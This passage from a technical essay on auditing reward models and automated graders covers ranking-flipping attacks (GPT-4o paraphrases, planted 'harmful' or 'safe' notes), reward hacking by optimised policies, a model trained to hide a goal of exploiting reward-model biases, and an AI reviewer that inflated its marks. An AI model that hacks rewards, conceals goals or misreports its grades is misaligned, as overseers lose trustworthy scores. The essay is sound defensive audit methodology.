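A feature that represents quality should stay the same when an answer's wording changes but its quality doesn't. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses this idea to sort features. It describes attempts to flip a reward model's ranking by altering pairs of answers that the model had ranked correctly. In one method, GPT-4o paraphrases the words that most influence the score. In another, the better answer gets a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gets a note that it is helpful and safe. With a recent Skywork model built on Llama, paraphrasing flipped 41% of the correctly ranked pairs from a harmlessness dataset, and the added notes flipped 36%.

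For each feature, the study measures the absolute difference in activation between the two answers and compares the average before and after the alteration. A feature is unstable if that average changes a lot and stable if it hardly changes. Unstable features are good candidates for surface cues. But the study notes that some stable features were close to zero throughout, so stability doesn't identify quality. Even an active stable feature might track an answer's topic or length, which a paraphrase can leave mostly unchanged.

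Two repairs use the SAE features. The first suppresses the 200 features that the alterations activate most, and the second adds a learned weighted sum of all the features to the score. In the Skywork model, the second repair restored the correct ranking in 81.3% of the pairs flipped by the notes, and in 68.7% when the notes had a new wording. These are conflict pairs, in which the better answer carries the worse note. A grader might reasonably give some weight to a warning, but not to one that anybody could add. Paraphrased pairs were harder to repair. The first method restored 29.5% of them and the second 20.5%, so most of the instability under paraphrase remained.

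### The case against SAEs

An SAE's reconstruction error can change the reward. Sun and colleagues used SAEs that other researchers had trained on the base Llama model. In the first ten layers, replacing Skywork's activations with the SAE's reconstructions changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, even with no features removed. Their accuracy tables don't report results for this replacement alone, so part of the reported change may come from the replacement rather than from removing features.

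The error grew by orders of magnitude in later layers, so the researchers searched only the first ten. Most of the format features were in layers 1 to 3. Those layers are a good place to look for features that detect formatting such as asterisks, but a judgment about whether an answer is correct probably forms later. SAEs trained on the reward model itself, as in *SAFER*, can be used to study the later layers.

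Features can also split one property among several features or merge several properties into one. SARM has one feature for "calculations and programming" and another for "numerical calculations", and the same sentence about reusable code is an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". If detecting errors were split among separate features for arithmetic, units and missing cases, no single feature would track correctness, although the group might. In the earlier example where correct answers always showed their working, an SAE would probably have merged the two properties into a single feature, which couldn't be used to tell which one the grader uses.

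Simpler methods may also reduce some of these biases. Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations. In Skywork, accuracy rose to 81.5% on Hard pairs but fell to 20.8% on Easy pairs and 54.0% on Normal ones. They conclude that effective debiasing requires an SAE. But this baseline subtracts the full difference even from answers without Markdown, and the drop on Easy pairs suggests that it overcorrected. Fein and colleagues reduced length and hedging biases without an SAE by using a gentler method, which removes only the component along a bias direction.

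*Preference Instability in Reward Models* compares classifiers that detect whether someone has altered a pair. On paraphrased pairs with the Skywork model, a classifier reached 94.6% accuracy using SAE features and 50.9% using raw activations. The SAE computes its features from the raw activations, so it can't have added information. But the study averages over the tokens of an answer, which loses more information from raw activations than from SAE features. If an activation is 1 on one token and −1 on the next, its average is 0, the same as for an activation that stays at 0. A feature that counts only positive values averages 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Some of the gap may therefore come from the averaging, although the study reports that SAE features also beat other baselines.

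Some of the classifier's 94.6% accuracy also came from recognising GPT-4o's style. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases, still well above the 53.5% for raw activations. And the classifier only has to detect that a pair has changed, not which answer is better.

Zhang and colleagues compared SARM's trained SAE with a randomly initialised layer of the same size. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 73.6% with the SAE and 68.4% with the random layer. A reward model can therefore score well without features that anyone has tried to interpret. Training also adjusted the layers below the fixed SAE, so those layers could have learned to activate an existing feature for a new reason.

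### Has anyone found a feature for quality?

None of these studies identifies a feature that follows quality across changes of topic and style. The strongest results concern formatting, where researchers isolated the cue, removed the features and tested the model on conflict pairs. For safety, they have shown that features affect the score, but not that those features respond to safety rather than to refusals. For SARM's features for helpful and technical content, the only evidence is their labels and weights. GPT-4o labeled these features by reading examples from RM-Bench, but the researchers don't report how any feature behaved on the benchmark's Hard pairs.

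The lack of such a finding is only weak evidence that no such feature exists, because nobody has searched for it in this way. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and the searches targeted safety, format, hacking and instability. On Normal pairs, reward models still identify many of the better answers after their format features are removed, so something else in them correlates with quality.

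A search through all the features would have to allow for luck. Suppose a researcher has 200 conflict pairs and counts how often each of 16,384 features is more active in the better answer. A feature unrelated to quality will average about 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. If all the features were unrelated to quality and independent of one another, the best of them would still reach about 64%. A real quality feature should keep its accuracy on new conflict pairs about other topics, with other cues favouring the worse answer.

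## What should an audit of an automated grader check?

Because there is no known quality feature to look for, an auditor has to test a particular grader on stated inputs for a stated use. Based on the argument so far, the six suggested steps are to name the property being graded and who or what will use the score, examine the training labels, measure accuracy on conflict pairs, compare the grader's verdicts with probe results, confirm suspected causes by intervention, and repeat the tests on a policy optimised against the grader.

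### Naming the property and the consumer

Whether a score helps or harms depends on how it is used. If a developer uses the running example's grader to pick the best of 16 answers from the policy in the earlier optimisation example, the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 85%. If the developer picks the best of 64, the share falls to 53%, because 47% of such batches contain a wrong answer three units longer, which always scores highest.

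The auditor should define the graded property in words that someone can apply without seeing the score, such as "the final result matches the answer key", and write down how the score is used.

A grader fails this check if its intended use requires something that training didn't provide, such as scores that a filter can compare across prompts. The audit can't go ahead if careful experts disagree about which answers have the property being graded. The experts who checked LLMBar agreed on 94% of pairs, which is enough agreement to test a grader against.

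### Examining the labels

Preference training favors reward models that predict the training labels, including the mistaken ones. An auditor therefore needs to know who made the labels, what instructions the labelers had, and where they tend to make mistakes.

An easy first step is to calculate how often each measurable cue predicts the label by itself. In the running example, length alone predicts 81% of the raters' choices. Length is therefore worth testing, but this result doesn't establish a flaw, because better answers may be longer.

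Experts should then relabel a sample in which half the pairs are conflict pairs, where the correct answer is the shorter one. With 100 pairs of each kind, they would find about 25 rater errors among the conflict pairs and about 5 among the others. The difference of 20 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points. A random sample of 200 pairs would contain only about 40 conflict pairs, which would widen the margin to ±14 points. The labels fail this check if the error rate depends on the cue, because training will teach the grader the same dependence.

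This works only for cues and qualities that somebody has listed. Nadaf's library includes an index that is high for any listed quality that the tests cover poorly, which helps auditors see some of the gaps.

### How many conflict pairs?

A grader that gets every conflict pair wrong can still score 80% on a benchmark where only a fifth of the pairs are conflict pairs. The auditor should report accuracy on them separately. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin is about

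1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Conflict pairs | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 75% | Margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±8.5 | ±5.9 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±4.2 | ±2.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.7 | ±1.9 |

Suppose a developer requires 70% and the grader gets 75%. On 100 pairs the interval runs from 66.5% to 83.5%, so the grader's true accuracy could be below the requirement. It would take about 400 pairs to show that the grader meets it, with an interval from 70.8% to 79.2%. (The developer should set the requirement before seeing the result.) If the 400 pairs are split equally between length, tone, formatting and flattery, the margin for each cue is again up to 10 points. The formula also assumes independent pairs, so an auditor who uses 100 questions with four rewrites each may learn little more than from 100 pairs.

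An audit can compare two graders more precisely by testing them on the same pairs, because the difficulty of the pairs then affects both. Mukherjee and Sitaram used the same 590 items to test a probe and the verdicts of the judge it was reading. The probe was 4.9 points more accurate, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 8.3. If they had treated the two results as coming from separate samples, the interval would have been about −0.2 to 10.0, which includes zero.

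Conflict pairs should also vary in how strongly the cue favours the wrong answer. The running example's grader ranks the correct answer first when the wrong one is two units longer, but not when it is three. It would therefore score 100% accuracy in an audit that used only pairs like the training pairs.

A low result means that the grader is unfit for uses where such pairs are common.

### Comparing verdicts with probes

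When a grader fails on conflict pairs, a probe helps show whether the grader needs new training pairs or only better use of the information it already has.

An auditor can claim that the grader holds hidden information about quality only if the probe outperforms a classifier given only surface features, especially where the surface-confound score is high. The probe must also outperform that classifier on new topics and on pairs where a different cue favours the wrong answer.

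A probe may need only a few hundred human labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram used 256 to compare several remedies on 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. The judges' verdicts were right 56.8% of the time on average, and a prompt telling them to ignore length and position raised this to 61.7%. The probe reached 68.2%, but its advantage came mostly from benchmarks where length predicts the label, which is where the controls are needed.

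### Confirming causes

A cue that accompanies a grader's mistakes may not cause them. The simplest test is to edit the text. The auditor first changes the cue while keeping quality fixed, as Xu and colleagues did with their reviewers' notes, and then changes the quality while keeping the cue fixed, for instance by altering one digit of a result. With access to the weights, the auditor can also remove or patch the suspected component and check whether the score changes as it did when the text was edited.

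Every intervention on activations needs a comparison with a random one of the same size. Mukherjee and Sitaram at first found a correlation of about 0.97 between the direct contributions of components in reward models and their causal effects. A check against random attention heads showed that this was an artefact, and the corrected correlation was 0.32.

An auditor who intervenes on a suspected cue should compare the change in score with the change from a random intervention. If the random intervention moves the score as much, the auditor hasn't confirmed that the cue affects the score. The grader fails the audit if a confirmed cue moves the score enough to reverse rankings that matter to whoever uses them.

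### Testing on the optimised policy

Training a policy against a grader produces more of the answers that the grader overrates, so tests on ordinary answers no longer show how accurate the grader is once training starts. The auditor should collect fresh answers from the trained policy, have experts judge them without seeing the grader's scores, and repeat the earlier tests. The grader fails if its accuracy drops by more than the margin of error, or if the average score rises while the experts see no improvement.

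In the optimisation example, the grader's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 71% at the mildest setting. A hundred pairs would be enough to reveal that drop, but they would be hard to collect. Only 11% of the policy's answers are wrong at that setting, so the experts would have to check more than 900 to find 100 wrong ones.

An auditor who can't query the reward model can infer differences in score from the policy, because the change in an answer's probability depends on its reward. In the same example, at strength 1, long wrong answers grow from 1% to 3.14% of the output, a factor of 3.14, and short wrong ones shrink from 39% to 7.68%, a factor of 0.197. The logarithm of 3.14/0.197 is 2.77, which is the gap between their scores.

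Real policies write too many different answers to count this way. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to pick out the optimised policy's answer from a set of answers otherwise written by the starting policy. The network's score is their estimate of the reward, and it correlated with the true reward at 0.89 or better. They then split the estimate into SAE features and flag those whose contribution is unusually large on known examples of reward hacking. Because the method needs known examples, it may miss new kinds of hacking.

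### Wording the finding

"The reward model is 91% accurate" is a bad finding, even for the running example, where it is nearly true. The 91% is agreement with raters, and it would be the same if the grader responded to shown working and not to correctness. A finding should say what the score tracks, over which inputs and for which use. If changing one digit of the result moves the score, the auditor could write:

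> On arithmetic problems with one right result, the grader's score tracks whether the result is correct and, more weakly, how long the answer is. A wrong result lowered the score by 2.02, and each unit of length raised it by 0.92. The grader ranked the correct answer first in all 400 pairs where the wrong answer was one or two units longer, but in none of the 100 where it was three longer. It is fit for choosing the best of 16 answers from the current policy, but not for choosing the best of 64 or for training the policy. No test covered other subjects.

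If changing the digit has no effect, the same 91% calls for a different finding:

> On these problems, the score tracks whether an answer shows its working and, more weakly, how long it is. Replacing a correct result with a wrong one did not change the score. The grader agreed with raters on 91% of the training pairs because every correct answer there showed its working and no wrong answer did. The grader is not fit for use where answers may show their working and still be wrong.

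Both findings avoid the word "quality" because it would invite readers to extend the results to other tasks. The 400 correct rankings in the first finding still allow an error rate of up to about 0.75% on similar pairs. If the auditor has also used probes and interventions, the finding should distinguish between what the auditor could decode, what influenced the score and what the grader used. A sentence such as "a probe could read correctness from layer 20, but removing that direction did not change the score" is clumsy, but it avoids implying that the grader uses correctness.

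### OpenAI's audits of coding tests

The tests in a coding benchmark grade solutions, although they are ordinary programs rather than learned models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't specify. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

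An engineer can find that fault by reading one line, but a reward model has no such line, so auditing one takes probes and interventions. Even when tests are readable, the choice of cases limits what an audit can find. The audit of readable tests covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found 82 flawed. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, but the rate among the other 362 problems is unknown. Choosing problems that a strong model failed also works better for finding tests that reject correct solutions than for finding tests that accept wrong ones.

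*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same limitation in its own pilot, which rechecked only the answers that strict scoring had marked wrong. Rechecking all 4,128 answers made it possible to also estimate how often strict scoring marked wrong answers correct. An audit of a reward model should likewise sample both high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass,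 a problem the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the unflagged tasks, so the true total may be higher.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set published on LessWrong, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure but compatible with it, because the audit counts ambiguous tasks and tests that are too narrow, but not tests that are too lenient.

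### Testing the auditors

An audit may find nothing wrong because the auditors missed something. In 2025, Anthropic tried to measure this risk by training a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and keep that goal secret, then asking teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Because people can do such an exercise only once, Anthropic later gave it to AI agents. In its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to success, which supports including both in an audit.

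The auditors in that exercise examined a policy, but the same design applies to graders. A developer could train a copy of a reward model on data with a planted cue, as Yang and colleagues did with an opening phrase, and give it to auditors who don't know what the cue is. If they miss it, their failure to find problems in the original model is only weak evidence that it has none. If they find it, that is some evidence that their methods work, though Anthropic cautions that planted behaviours may differ from those that arise on their own.

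The interpretability part of an audit has no settled standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes a framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about mechanisms. It also lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability methods. For now, an auditor has to state the controls in full instead of citing a standard.

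### Cost

The audit of the running example would take about 1,500 expert judgments: 200 relabelled pairs, 400 conflict pairs and just over 900 answers from the trained policy. OpenAI's engineers did a similar number of reviews for SWE-Bench Pro (five for each of 286 tasks), and reviewing a coding task takes far longer than checking a sum. An audit of 1,500 judgments is a lot of work for a small developer, but it is small compared with some of the training sets described above, which have 80,000 or more preference pairs.

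Checks during training can also be sparse. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) analyses training in which a strong verifier checks only some of the answers that a weak one has rewarded. If each of these answers is checked with probability p and any correction to its reward is divided by p, the expected reward is the same as if all of them were checked. Suppose the weak verifier gives a hack a reward of 1 when it should get 0, and the strong verifier checks 10% of answers. A hack that the strong verifier catches gets 1 − 1/0.1 = −9, and the unchecked 90% keep their reward of 1, so the average over all hacks is 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−9) = 0. However, the individual rewards become much noisier.

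The same analysis suggests that a trainer can skip the full check on some prompts. When all the answers to a prompt pass, and either all are hacks or all are correct, a full check leaves their rewards equal and the policy update unchanged. An auditor who wants to know how often the grader is wrong still has to check these prompts, because the audit should find any on which every answer is a hack.

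AI auditors are cheaper than engineers, and in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), agents audited 168 benchmarks. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models together found 83.3% of the issues that experts had corrected in one biology benchmark. Giving the models summaries of how agents had performed the tasks raised this to 87.5%, apparently one more issue out of 24.

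But an AI auditor that gives marks is also a grader and has a grader's weaknesses. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes one that rounded its overall mark up just far enough for acceptance in 17 of 23 cases. Even when it correctly flagged a planted flaw as critical, it didn't lower the relevant mark as far as its rubric required. The paper suggests having language models list findings and using a fixed rule to turn these into a verdict. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) comes close to this. Its AI auditor applied a fixed list of criteria in order, and a program checked every quotation against the records. A second AI auditor graded all 21 cases blind, and the researchers reviewed the grades.

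### Closed weights

An auditor without access to a grader's weights can still name the property being graded, test conflict pairs, edit cues in the text and score a trained policy's answers. Behavioural tests can be effective at finding problems. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models with planted behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access, and in 58.0% with a tool that used another model to write many varied prompts. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's experience. But the *AuditBench* results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour in, so neither finding settles which tools would work best on a grader.

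Finding a bias is only part of an audit, and behavioural tests can't reliably show which repair a grader needs. The auditor of a closed grader should report which changes in the text moved the score and by how much, and make no claims about the grader's internal states. That is enough for a customer deciding whether to use the grader. The developer needs more information to repair it, and can look for that in the weights.

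### Auditors who share the raters' mistakes

If the auditor treats the raters' choices as correct, the audit only measures how well the grader predicts its raters. The audit's labels need to come from another source, such as answer keys, running the code, or experts with enough time to check each claim. Helpfulness may have no answer key, so the auditor has to report whose judgment the score was compared with.

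Using an LLM judge as the auditor raises the same difficulty. The pilot for *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, although it was also one of the twelve models under evaluation. The researchers added a small judge from another developer, then decided by hand the 174 cases where the two judges disagreed and 64 of the cases where they agreed. Checking agreed cases is important because two judges can make the same mistake. Even with no errors in those 64, the error rate among all the agreed cases could still have been nearly 5%.

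### Training against the audit

Training a grader on the audit's conflict pairs may be worthwhile, but the auditor then learns much less from its accuracy on those pairs. Suppose the developer in the running example adds correctly labelled conflict pairs, in which the wrong answer is one unit longer, to the original 1,000 pairs. With 400 extra pairs, the length weight falls from 0.92 to 0.27, and with 800 it reaches zero. With 1,600 it is −0.31, so the grader now penalises length. The graders trained with 400 and 1,600 extra pairs both pass the test that the original failed, in which wrong answers are three units longer. Such conflict pairs can't distinguish a repaired grader from an overcorrected one, so the auditor also needs pairs of equally good answers that differ in length.

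OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, so they had evidently seen this material in training. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting the scores.

Internal measures can also become unreliable once the policy is retrained. Beigi and colleagues flag features that contribute to hacking, then retrain the policy, in one version with a penalty on those features. They report less hacking, with capabilities within 3% of the original model's. But a low reading on the flagged features no longer shows that the hacking has stopped, because the new policy may hack in ways those features don't detect. Checking for this requires independent judgments of the new policy's answers.

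An audit can lose value when it is reused, because a developer who passes last year's test may have learned only how to pass it. An auditor can slow this loss by writing new conflict pairs after the grader is final, keeping them private, and including cues that the developer hasn't trained against. Each audit therefore requires some new work. At least one measure should never be used for training.
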